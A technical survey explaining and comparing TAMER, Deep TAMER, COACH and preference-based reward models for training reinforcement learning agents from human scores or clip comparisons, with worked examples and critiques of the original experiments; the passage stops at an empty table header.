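# TAMER, Deep TAMER, COACH and preference-based reward models: a comparison of ways to learn from human feedback

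## Teaching an agent by judging its behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that acts, improves by trial and error. Normally a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each thing the agent does, and the agent looks for behaviour that maximises its total reward. In a smaller family of methods, a person instead watches the agent, or short clips of it, and judges what it did, and the algorithm has to learn competent behaviour from those judgements alone. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) dates from 2008. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), Deep TAMER and preference learning with deep neural networks all date from 2017, and Deep COACH dates from 2019.

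### Why judge instead of programming or showing

For some tasks, people can easily recognise success but find it hard to write a reward function for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function of pixels and joint angles corresponds to a properly scrambled egg. A programmer can write a rough substitute, but the agent then maximises that substitute, even if doing so doesn't accomplish the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) wanted an agent in the game Minecraft to keep walking clockwise round the edge of a room. An obvious approach would be to reward the agent at each corner and penalise it for crossing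 the middle. They expect that an ordinary reinforcement learner would then stay at one corner and collect the reward indefinitely, a failure that anyone watching could recognise.

The other common way to specify a task is to demonstrate it and have the agent imitate. This fails when nobody can demonstrate the task. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, mention robots with more motors than a person can control through any simple interface, and simulated helicopters, which only an expert can fly. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, which are awkward to demonstrate in such a body but which most people can recognise. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete but can still give useful feedback.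 An agent that learns from judgements is also not inherently limited to its trainer's level of skill, as an imitator tends to be.

Knox and Stone also argue that judging requires less of a person than giving advice, since a trainer may know that the agent has just done badly without knowing why. They think judging a performance takes less mental effort than performing the task, too. That is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and did not measure it.

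A judgement gives the agent less information than a demonstration, though, because a demonstration contains the right action. A score of −1 rules out one action and leaves the agent to find a better one by itself. The trainer doesn't need to perform the task well but does need to judge it well, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the agent's final performance could depend on the trainer's skill at giving feedback.

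### A robot and a ball

The standard vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example, such as a wheeled robot that should stay near a ball. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a real TurtleBot robot on tasks of roughly this kind. It used camera images to choose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, but a toy version can be much simpler.

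A *state* is the situation the agent is in. The toy robot has two states, near the ball and far from it. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The robot can either stay where it is or drive, which takes it to the ball if it is far away and makes it overshoot if it is already there. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. Here it is 1 if the step ends near the ball and 0 otherwise.

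Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.5 a reward that comes two steps later counts for a quarter of its value. An agent becomes myopic as γ approaches 0 and farsighted as γ approaches 1 (Poole and Lee, 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*).

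Two quantities summarise how good things look from a given point. The *state value* V(s) is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and keeps to its current policy:

V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *action value* Q(s,a) is the same total for an agent that first takes action a, whatever its policy would have picked, and follows the policy from then on. Where the result of an action is certain, as it is for the toy robot, this comes to Q(s,a) = r + γV(s′), with s′ standing for the next state. The *advantage* is the gap between the two:

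A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

It measures how much better the action is than the agent's current average behaviour in that state.

Suppose the robot is still a beginner. Far from the ball it always drives, but beside the ball it stays or drives with equal probability. With γ = 0.5, V(near) is 1.2 and V(far) is 1.6. Being far is worth more because from there the robot always comes back and earns its point, while beside the ball it misses the point half the time. Staying near the ball has an action value of 1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.6, and driving off has 0 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. Subtracting V(near) gives an advantage of +0.4 for staying and −0.4 for driving off.

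Once the robot has improved until it always stays, V(near) and the action value of staying both rise to 2, so staying has an advantage of 0. Driving off now has an advantage of −1. Staying is as correct as before, but it is no longer better than what the robot already does. COACH is based on the idea that human praise fades in much the same way.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) remove the reward function and write what remains as MDP\R. The trainer alone then decides what counts as correct. To measure performance objectively, many experimenters still test on tasks with a known reward, which they hide from the agent. In one Minecraft task, for example, Arumugam and colleagues recorded a hidden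 reward of +200 for reaching a gold block and −1 for every step on the way.

### Regression and policy gradient

*Regression* means fitting a function to examples, each an input paired with a number, so that the function's predictions lie close to those numbers. The learner typically does this by making the squared errors small. If a trainer scores "stay when near" three times, with +1, +1 and −1, the single prediction with the smallest total squared error is the average, one third. A method that learns during the training session can avoid redoing the whole fit by moving its prediction part of the way towards each new score. The prediction can therefore fall even when the trainer approves, for example when it is 3 and the next score is +1.

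*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and after each action the algorithm shifts them. Arumugam and colleagues use a form with the advantage in it, which for a single action amounts to

θ ← θ + α A(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction to change θ to make action a more probable in state s, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The update makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

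Suppose the beginner robot stays beside the ball with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half when θ = 0. If it stays, the direction is +0.5 and the advantage is +0.4, so with α = 1 the parameter rises by 0.2 and the probability of staying rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. If it drives off instead, the direction is −0.5 and the advantage is −0.4. Their product is again 0.2, so this mistake raises the probability of staying by the same amount.

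### Four ways to use a judgement

The simplest way to use a person's scores is to treat them as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but this has two problems. First, Christiano and colleagues point out that such systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically score. Second, people don't give praise the way a reward function does. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which treating scores as reward often produced "positive reward cycles". For example, if a trainer gives the ball robot +1 whenever it drives up to the ball and nothing while it sits there, the robot collects the most reward by repeatedly leaving and coming back.

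In TAMER, the trainer watches the agent act and gives *scalar feedback*, a number such as +1 or −1. The algorithm uses regression to fit a *human-reward model*, Ĥ(s,a), which predicts the score the trainer would give to action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. Deep TAMER (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) keeps this scheme but makes Ĥ a deep neural network so that the state can be a raw image. COACH uses the score in place of the advantage in the policy-gradient formula, which makes a *direct policy update* without a model of the trainer. Deep COACH does the same with a deep network as the policy.

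In preference-based methods, a person instead judges which of two short clips of behaviour is better. This judgement is a *preference label*. The algorithm uses many such labels to fit a *preference-based reward model*, r̂(s,a), under which preferred clips have the higher summed reward, and then trains a policy on r̂ by ordinary reinforcement learning. Poole and Lee class this fitting as classification because the label is a choice and not a number, whereas TAMER's is regression.

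| Method | What the person supplies | What the algorithm learns | How the agent picks an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Scores, given while watching | Human-reward model Ĥ(s,a) | Highest predicted score |
| Deep TAMER | Scores, given while watching | Ĥ(s,a) as a deep network that takes images | Highest predicted score |
| COACH and Deep COACH | Scores, given while watching | The policy itself | COACH draws from the policy's probabilities; Deep COACH takes the most probable action |
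| Preference-based reward models | Choices between two clips | Reward model r̂(s,a), and a policy trained on it | As the trained policy dictates |

The methods also differ in who has to look ahead, which the table doesn't show. A TAMER agent chooses the action with the highest immediate score, as if γ were 0, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer weighs the long-term consequences before pressing the button. COACH also relies on the trainer to look ahead, because it treats feedback as an advantage, which accounts for future rewards. A preference-based reward model assigns a reward to each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm must then find the behaviour with the highest total reward by trial and error, which takes many attempts.

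### Human labels and agent steps

Papers in this field often claim *sample efficiency*, which means that a method learns from little data. There are two kinds of data: *human labels*, which are the scores or comparisons that a person supplies, and *agent steps*, which are the actions the agent takes while it learns. A method can need few labels but many steps, or the reverse.

With TAMER and COACH, the person watches live, so an hour of training yields only an hour of agent experience. Preference learning removes this limit because the agent practises in a simulator unwatched and the person sees only a small sample of clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. That much experience is easier to gather in a simulator, which can run much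 faster than real time, than on a physical robot, which cannot and which wears out.

Warnell and colleagues make this point against Christiano and colleagues, whose method they say needs around ten million simulator steps. They say their own needs a few thousand steps and no simulator during training. These figures count agent steps, and Arumugam and colleagues complain that Warnell and colleagues' paper never reports how many feedback signals the trainers had to give.

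Percentages can also obscure the difference between the number of human labels and the number of steps the agent takes. Christiano and colleagues report that their method needs feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. A thousand labels over 100,000 steps would be 1 per cent. If the agent ran for a million steps with the same thousand labels, the figure would fall to 0.1 per cent, although the person would have done the same amount of work.

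## TAMER: predicting the trainer's score and choosing the best-rated action

Knox and Stone first built TAMER for Tetris, where a person has time to judge each move before the next one. A year later, they extended it to faster tasks, in which several actions happen before the trainer can press a button. The later version runs the same loop but adds a rule for deciding which actions a score applies to.

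### The basic loop

In these papers the human-reward model Ĥ is linear. A programmer describes each state and action by a list of numbers called *features*, written φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

Ĥ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

All the weights start at zero. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It reads the score h that the trainer has given since the previous step. The trainers in the 2009 experiments had one key for approval and one for disapproval.
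2. If h is zero, it leaves the weights alone and goes straight to step 4.
3. Otherwise it compares h with the score that Ĥ predicted, and shifts the weights to make the error smaller.
4. It computes Ĥ for every action available in the current state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In Tetris, shapes made of four blocks fall onto a grid, and the player tries to complete rows, which then disappear. Each action the TAMER agent takes is the final placement of a shape. The program describes the board with 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). It calculates how each legal placement would change these features, and Ĥ predicts a score from the change.

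Suppose the only feature is the number of holes a placement adds. The agent adds two holes and the trainer gives −1. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The model now predicts −0.6 for any placement that adds three holes and 0 for any that adds none, including on boards the trainer has never seen.

The agent behaves as the trainer wants if Ĥ ranks the actions in each state correctly, even when its predicted scores are inaccurate. Knox and Stone point out that with small steps and a short training session, Ĥ may never reach the trainer's actual scores.

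Knox and Stone found that TAMER mostly doesn't need a separate way of trying out new actions, such as occasionally acting at random, though reinforcement learners usually do. If the agent keeps taking a bad action, a good trainer keeps punishing it until that action's predicted score falls below another's, and the agent switches. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about a good action, because the trainer will then be satisfied with a worse one.

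### Spreading a score over recent actions

A Tetris agent makes less than one placement per second, so the trainer can score each placement separately. When an agent takes several steps per second, the trainer can't do this, and the algorithm has to decide which recent actions each delayed score refers to, a problem called *credit assignment*.

Knox and Stone assume that each press of the button is about one action, though the program can't tell which. They therefore choose a probability density f(x) for the trainer's delay of x seconds. The credit c of an action is the probability that the trainer meant that action:

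c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from the end of the action back to its start, with both times measured in seconds before the press

The credits of all recent actions add up to 1. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) based the shape of f on a 1984 psychological study that timed how long people took to search a display and press a button. A gamma distribution, which rises quickly and has a long tail, fitted those times well. Other experiments use a simpler uniform distribution, which treats every delay within a fixed range as equally likely. With either distribution, Knox and Stone give no credit to anything that happened less than 0.2 seconds before the trainer's feedback, since people can't react that fast.

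MacGlashan and colleagues ran TAMER on a TurtleBot robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds, using a uniform delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. About 18 actions fit in that 0.6-second range (0.6 / 0.033), so they share each feedback signal, and each gets a credit of 0.055 (0.033 / 0.6). The six most recent actions get no credit, nor do actions that ended more than 0.8 seconds before the signal.

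Suppose the robot turned for the first 12 of those 18 steps and drove forward for the last 6, and the trainer then pressed +1. Turning gets 12 × 0.055 = 0.66 of the credit and driving forward gets 0.33. (The missing 0.01 belongs to a step that only partly falls in the range.) If the model has one weight per action, both at zero, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight for turning to 0.066 and the one for driving forward to 0.033. The trainer may well have been praising the robot for finally driving forward, in which case the update raises the wrong weight more. TAMER relies on later signals, which cover different mixtures of actions, to correct this.

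Knox and colleagues suspect that trainers also score what they expect the agent to do next, as a dog owner might shout "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. They cite an experiment in a virtual kitchen in which 15 of 18 trainers rewarded the agent for facing an empty bowl or tray it had never handled. No distribution of delays can account for this kind of feedback, so TAMER would credit it to whatever the agent had done just before.

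### The windowed loss

The 2009 paper gives its learning rule as pseudocode. The program multiplies the features of each recent action by that action's credit, adds them up, and feeds the total into the linear model. The error is the difference between h and the resulting prediction. This is gradient descent on the loss

L = ½ ( h − Σ cₜ Ĥ(sₜ,aₜ) )²

where the sum runs over the window of recent actions. Warnell and colleagues also write out this loss, but they print the square inside the bracket, on the predictions alone. That doesn't match the pseudocode, in which the whole difference is squared, and is presumably a misprint.

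The loss measures only how far the weighted sum of the predictions is from the score. In the TurtleBot example, predicting 1 for both actions fits the +1 almost exactly, but so does predicting 1.5 for turning and 0 for driving forward. The model can't separate the two actions' contributions until it is trained on signals that cover them in different proportions. Deep TAMER replaces the sum with a separate error for each action.

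Not all papers that use the name TAMER use this rule. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) describe their earlier work as multiplying the score by each action's credit and using the result as that action's label. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which trained agents on recorded voice feedback, does the same. With these labels, a +1 on the TurtleBot would give each of the 18 actions a target of 0.055, whereas the windowed loss would push the prediction towards 1 if the robot had done the same thing throughout. Shrinking every prediction by the same factor doesn't change which action is rated highest, so this difference in scale is harmless by itself.

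In a third version, each action gets a single label that combines its shares of all the signals that might be about it. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used this version in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, and MacGlashan and colleagues used it on the TurtleBot. Ten quick presses of +1 can then produce a label roughly ten times as large as one press would.

### Why the agent looks no further than the next score

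TAMER can use a discount factor of 0 because it relies on the trainer to look ahead. Knox and colleagues give the example of checkers. An ordinary reward function for this game is zero until the end, so a reinforcement learner has to work out which of its many moves lost the game. A human trainer can object to a losing move as soon as it is made, even if it doesn't lead to an immediate capture. The score already reflects the move's long-term value, so TAMER doesn't need to add up future scores.

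Predicting the trainer's score and choosing the best-rated action turns a reinforcement learning problem into a much easier regression problem. TAMER only has to assign credit over the second or so before the trainer presses the button, instead of over a whole game.

It also means that the trainer has to teach individual actions rather than just a goal. Knox and colleagues note that someone training a myopic agent to find its way must communicate which way to turn at each corner. An agent that looked ahead could learn from a reward for arriving, and Knox and Stone (2014) later developed such a variant, VI-TAMER. The assumption also requires trainers to be right about long-term consequences, because nothing in TAMER will correct the mistake if they approve of a move that looks good but turns out badly ten steps later.

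### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people, five who knew artificial intelligence well and four with no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. Each person practised on two agents, and Knox and Stone report results from the third. By their third game, these agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The table compares this with the published results of programs that learned without a human trainer.

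| Method | Mean lines cleared at game 3 | Mean lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than anything else in the table, but the genetic algorithm's final score was nearly 9,000 times as high. Knox and Stone suggest two reasons for TAMER's low peak. Updating the weights a little after each score, with a constant step size, seems to work badly in Tetris, where other methods that learn this way also struggle. A linear model with 22 features might also be able to express an excellent policy but not predict a person's scores accurately. The trainers didn't think they could get any further, and most stopped giving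 feedback by the end of the fifth game.

The comparison uses the number of games played and leaves out human effort. The TAMER agents had help from someone who already understood Tetris and had practised teaching it, while the other programs had to learn for themselves which boards are good.

Mountain Car tests credit assignment. A simulated car has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain momentum. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, and the environment gives −1 for each step until it arrives. Knox and Stone modeled the trainer's delay here as uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so one action gets at most 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 of the credit for a signal. Nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty episodes (attempts at the hill), with the first agent for practice.

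Knox and Stone compared these agents with SARSA(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns action values Q(s,a) step by step from the environment's reward. They tuned one version to do well over 3 episodes and another to do well over 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the 3-episode version. They also beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two were about equal. This advantage is smaller than in Tetris, but the baseline was strong, because the tuning took at least fifty rounds of adjusting parameters and testing the result, and the comparison doesn't count the experience used in those rounds.

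Performance varied with the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers beat both versions of SARSA(λ) throughout, while agents taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

Both experiments gave the trainers a fixed goal. Knox and colleagues instead taught a wheeled robot called Nexi five behaviours, including going up to an object, keeping a conversational distance from it and turning away from it. They used the same algorithm for all five. In place of the linear model, it used one that predicts a score from the most similar past situations. Teaching Nexi to go to the object took 27 minutes of active training. Knox was the only trainer, so the study gives little evidence of how well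 other people would do.

Sessions with Nexi failed most often because the cameras lost track of the object and the robot kept acting on the object's last known position. The trainer could see where the object was and scored the robot accordingly, so the scores became labels for the wrong states. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. TAMER's regression depends on the trainer and the agent seeing the same situation, which is easier to guarantee in a simulator.

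### When the trainer is silent

In TAMER, Knox and Stone treat silence (h = 0) as missing data and skip the update, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped scoring an agent that is already good enough. The agent keeps choosing the action with the highest predicted score. In Tetris, most agents were playing without any feedback by the sixth game and kept clearing lines with a fixed policy. An algorithm that used the scores as ordinary reward would instead record a reward of zero for every silent step, and could gradually lose the high values it had learned for good moves. New scores can still damage what a TAMER agent has learned, and MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which praise does so.

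TAMER's model of its trainer, Ĥ, contains a rating for every action in every state, including actions that the agent didn't take. Another algorithm can use these ratings after the trainer has left. The agent wouldn't need Ĥ just to keep acting without feedback, since any stored policy can do that.

### TAMER+RL: adding an environment reward

TAMER learns quickly but often levels off early, whereas reinforcement learning is slow but can end up with a better policy. Knox and Stone tried to combine these advantages on tasks that have a reward function. They took two finished models from the Mountain Car trainers, one of roughly average quality and the best of the nineteen, and tested eight ways of using Ĥ in SARSA(λ). They ran each test for 500 episodes and repeated it at least 30 times.

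| How SARSA(λ) uses Ĥ | Total reward over 500 episodes |
|---|---|
| Adds Ĥ to the environment's reward, with a shrinking weight (reward shaping) | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Takes Ĥ as an extra input feature | Worse than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Starts with Q equal to a multiple of Ĥ | Small and inconsistent gain |
| Adds Ĥ to Q everywhere (Q augmentation) | Better than SARSA(λ) alone if Q starts low |
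| Has "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | Better with one Ĥ, much worse with the other |
| Adds Ĥ to Q only when choosing an action (action biasing) | Best |
| Lets TAMER choose the action with a shrinking probability (control sharing) | Second best |
| Converts Ĥ into a bonus for reaching better-rated states | Little effect |

Under action biasing, the agent takes the action that maximises

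Q(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a)

and β shrinks by 2 per cent after each episode, so after 100 episodes it is at about 13 per cent of its initial value. Ĥ steers the agent towards sensible actions early on, but the agent learns Q from the true reward alone. Reward shaping adds the trainer's opinion to the reward itself, which distorts Q until the weight has faded.

With the average Ĥ, several combinations beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the TAMER agent alone. With the best Ĥ, only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than the TAMER agent alone. When Knox and Stone ran SARSA(λ) for 1,000 episodes, almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 were still ahead of it.

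The bonus for better-rated states, which failed, uses only the highest predicted score in each state and discards the differences between actions. Knox and Stone infer from its failure that human scores mostly indicate which action is better in a given state and carry little information about which states are better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use such information.

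Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four most successful combinations on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing again performed best, and they were also less sensitive to the choice of β. Reward shaping, the method researchers most often propose for combining human scores with reinforcement learning, made no significant difference on the new task, even at its best setting. Knox and Stone conclude that Ĥ should influence which actions the agent tries but not how it learns Q.

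Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while reinforcement learning was already under way. Simply shrinking β over time doesn't work in this setting, so the program records which states and actions the trainer has recently given feedback on, raises β in similar situations, and lets it decay elsewhere. Both methods did better than SARSA(λ) alone in every condition. But there were only three runs per condition, one author did all the training, and they say the sample is too small for statistical significance.

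## Deep TAMER: the same idea from raw images

A linear model works for Tetris because a programmer has already reduced the board to 22 useful numbers. It works poorly on a screen image, where the state is a long list of pixel brightnesses and each pixel means little by itself. Warnell and colleagues wanted a person to be able to teach an agent within minutes, with only the screen image as the agent's input. They kept TAMER's basic loop and changed the model and the way it learns.

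The Deep TAMER paper tests its method on the Atari 2600 game Bowling. The state is the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. A linear model would need that many weights for each action.

### An encoder trained in advance

In Deep TAMER the human-reward model has two parts:

Ĥ(s,a) = z(f(s), a)

The first part, f, is an *encoder* that compresses the 51,200 numbers to 100 features. It is a convolutional neural network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Its 76,035 parameters are far too many to learn from the scores one person can give in 15 minutes.

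Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the encoder beforehand, without any human scores, as half of an *autoencoder*. The other half, a decoder that mirrors the encoder's structure, rebuilds the original screens from the 100 features. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. That difference can only be small if the 100 features capture most of what varies between screens. The screens came from simulated games in which the agent acted at random. After this stage, Warnell and colleagues discarded the decoder and froze the encoder, so human feedback never changes it.

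The trainer teaches the second part, z, a small network with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions. By that description, z has about 2,000 of the model's roughly 78,000 weights. A single pass through the network gives the program all four predicted scores, and it picks the action with the highest. When the trainer scores an action, the correction starts only from that action's output, although all four outputs share the layers below.

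The reconstruction error used in pre-training weights every pixel equally, so an encoder could reproduce the background well and still lose a small object that decides the game, such as a ball. The encoder also learns only from screens that random play reaches. That is probably enough in Bowling, where every game takes place on the same lane, but not in a game whose later levels only a skilled player reaches. These screens also have to be collected in advance. Warnell and colleagues used a simulator for this, so their point that Deep TAMER needs no simulator applies only to the session with the trainer.

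### A separate error for each action

Where TAMER compares the trainer's score with a weighted sum of predictions, Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately. For one action a in state s and one score h, the loss is

ℓ = w · ( Ĥ(s,a) − h )²

The weight w is TAMER's credit c, which Warnell and colleagues compute from a uniform distribution of delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds. The game runs at about 20 steps per second, so a step lasts 0.05 seconds and the 3.8-second window contains about 76 steps. Apart from those at the edges, all the steps in the window have the same weight, 0.05 / 3.8 or about 0.013, so w mainly determines which steps a score applies to.

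The new loss removes an ambiguity in the old one. In the TurtleBot example, predictions of 1.5 for turning and 0 for driving forward no longer fit a score of +1, because both predictions now have a target of 1. If the model is flexible enough, the best prediction for an action is the weighted average of all the scores whose windows included it:

Ĥ(s,a) = Σ w h / Σ w

If an action receives a score of +1 with a weight of 0.2 and a score of −1 with a weight of 0.1, its predicted score ends up at (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.3, or about 0.33. Ten quick presses of +1 give the action ten examples with a target of 1, not one example with a target of 10.

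Warnell and colleagues hypothesise that this loss better reflects how people score, because a score applies to individual actions rather than a sum. But the loss also gives the full score to all 76 steps, when the trainer may have been scoring only one or two. An irrelevant action that always comes just before good throws gets the same high rating as the throws. The model can tell them apart only if the action also comes before bad throws, whose low scores pull its average down.

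### A replay buffer for feedback

TAMER learns from each score once and then discards it. A neural network learns in small steps and usually needs to see each example many times, but people can't give scores any faster. Deep TAMER therefore keeps every score in a replay buffer, along with the steps it applies to, and trains on them repeatedly. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It observes the state, takes the action with the highest predicted score, and records the state, the action and the times at which the step began and ended.
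2. If the trainer has just given a score, it finds all the recent steps with a nonzero weight, adds them to the buffer with that score, and immediately updates z on them alone.
3. On every tenth step, it draws several past scores at random from the buffer, each with all of its steps, and updates z on those.

The immediate update lets the trainer see an effect straight away, and the buffer updates let the network learn more from old scores. Trainers gave a score about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network received about 4 immediate updates and 10 from the buffer. Deep reinforcement learning programs also use replay buffers, often to keep training stable, but Warnell and colleagues say they use theirs because feedback is sparse. They put no limit on its size, which is practical when a session produces only about 1,000 scores.

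### Nine trainers teach an agent to bowl

In Atari Bowling, the player moves a character up or down to choose where to release the ball, bowls, and can then curve the ball up or down once before it reaches the pins. The four actions are up, down, bowl and do nothing. Scoring follows ordinary ten-pin bowling, but without extra balls after the tenth frame, so the maximum score is 270.

Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, explain that the game is hard for an ordinary reinforcement learner because some points arrive late. When the player knocks down all the pins in one turn, the points arrive at the end of the next turn, together with that turn's points, so the learner has difficulty working out which throw earned them. A human trainer sees the pins fall and can press the button at once.

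Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two games, to learn the rules and provide a baseline score, and then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes while an experimenter answered questions. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the person trained it from scratch for 15 minutes. For comparison, nine trainers followed the same procedure with the original TAMER, which used a linear model of the screen for each action.

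On average, the Deep TAMER agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes. By the end of the session they had passed the score of a professional games tester. Six of the nine agents finished with better scores than their trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs. Xiao and colleagues put the average Deep TAMER score at around 180. The agents trained with the original TAMER learned nothing useful.

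Warnell and colleagues also compared Deep TAMER with three methods that use no live feedback:

| Method | How it learns | Result in Bowling |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | A deep network estimates action values Q(s,a) from the game's points | No useful policy in 15 minutes, nor after the usual 50–100 million steps |
| A3C | Sixteen copies of the agent play in parallel and train one policy | The same |
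| Deep Q-learning from demonstrations | Starts from recordings of human play | The previous best result, but below Deep TAMER |

The Deep TAMER paper suggests that live feedback beat demonstrations because Bowling is hard to play well but easy to judge. Anyone can see how many pins fell, even if they could not have timed the curve. This also explains how an agent can outperform its trainer. However, the trainers had played only two games, so beating them is a fairly low bar, and the tester's score is a more demanding comparison.

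### Why a long delay window worked

Warnell and colleagues varied one design choice, the assumed distribution of delays. Nine trainers used the uniform distribution and eight used a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which Knox and Stone had suggested. The agents trained with the uniform distribution did better.

The trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen to give a score, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or curve that mattered. If 2.0 and 0.28 are the shape and scale of the gamma distribution, as is usual, its average delay is 0.56 seconds, and it gives less than 1 per cent of the credit to steps more than 2 seconds old. The uniform distribution gives those steps more than half of the credit. With the gamma distribution, most of the credit went to steps on which the ball was already rolling.

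The paper gives the range as 0.2 to 4 seconds in the method section but as 0.28 to 4 seconds in the comparison of delays and its figure caption. The difference is less than two time steps and can hardly have affected the results.

Such a long window may suit Bowling better than other games. Once the ball starts to curve, further button presses do nothing, so it doesn't matter if the model rates them wrongly. In a game where every step matters, a score spread over nearly 4 seconds would reward many mistakes. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) ran a version of Deep TAMER in *GUIDE*, they kept the range of 0.2 to 4 seconds for a bowling game but shortened it to 0.2 to 1 second for two games set in mazes.

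### What the experiment left untested

Deep TAMER differs from TAMER in its encoder, its nonlinear network, its loss and its replay buffer. Warnell and colleagues changed all of these at once without testing them separately, so the experiment can't show which mattered. They think TAMER failed because a linear model can't handle pixels. That is plausible, but training a linear model on the 100 encoded features, with or without the buffer, would have tested it directly. They chose the other settings, such as the structure of the encoder, by intuition, and they used only one game. They say both limits are due to the difficulty of collecting data from human trainers.

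Two later studies tried the method with more people and more tasks. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) recruited 50 people to train agents in three games: a modified version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the agent chases a moving opponent. Actions in these games are continuous, such as the point to move to next, so the program can't compare the predicted scores of every possible action. The researchers added a second network, which learns to output the action for which Ĥ predicts the highest score.

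Zhang and colleagues ranked the trainers by their results on a set of cognitive tests. With five minutes of feedback, the top 15 trained bowling agents that scored about 10 points more than ordinary reinforcement learners with the same training time. Their agents learned faster than the reinforcement learners in the treasure hunt, but did about equally well in hide-and-seek. The pattern was similar for all 50 trainers. They conclude that the method has difficulty with more complex tasks.

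The *GUIDE* experiments used the same three games and also had 50 trainers. GUIDE turns each score into a reward, adds it to the reward from the game, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the total. In the bowling game, all the methods performed about equally. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than the Deep TAMER version's. But GUIDE had more to learn from, because Deep TAMER ignores the game's reward. GUIDE's trainers also rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse, instead of occasionally pressing buttons.

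The bowling results are weak evidence about the original Atari game. In the modified version, a single action sets where the ball starts, how far it rolls before curving and which way it curves, and the agent receives points after every roll. This removes the delayed reward that made the original difficult, which may be why plain reinforcement learning did so well.

### Bowling scores since then

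Warnell and colleagues chose Bowling because deep reinforcement learning agents in 2017 scored only 35 to 70 on it. The best agents have since scored much higher. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports 251 for its own agent and 260 for an earlier one, MuZero. It lists average scores of 161 for humans and 23 for random play.

These scores took a lot of experience. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues show that Agent57 was still at 34 after a billion frames, and they built a more efficient agent called MEME. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) and *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) give more recent comparisons.

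| Agent | Frames of experience | Bowling score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
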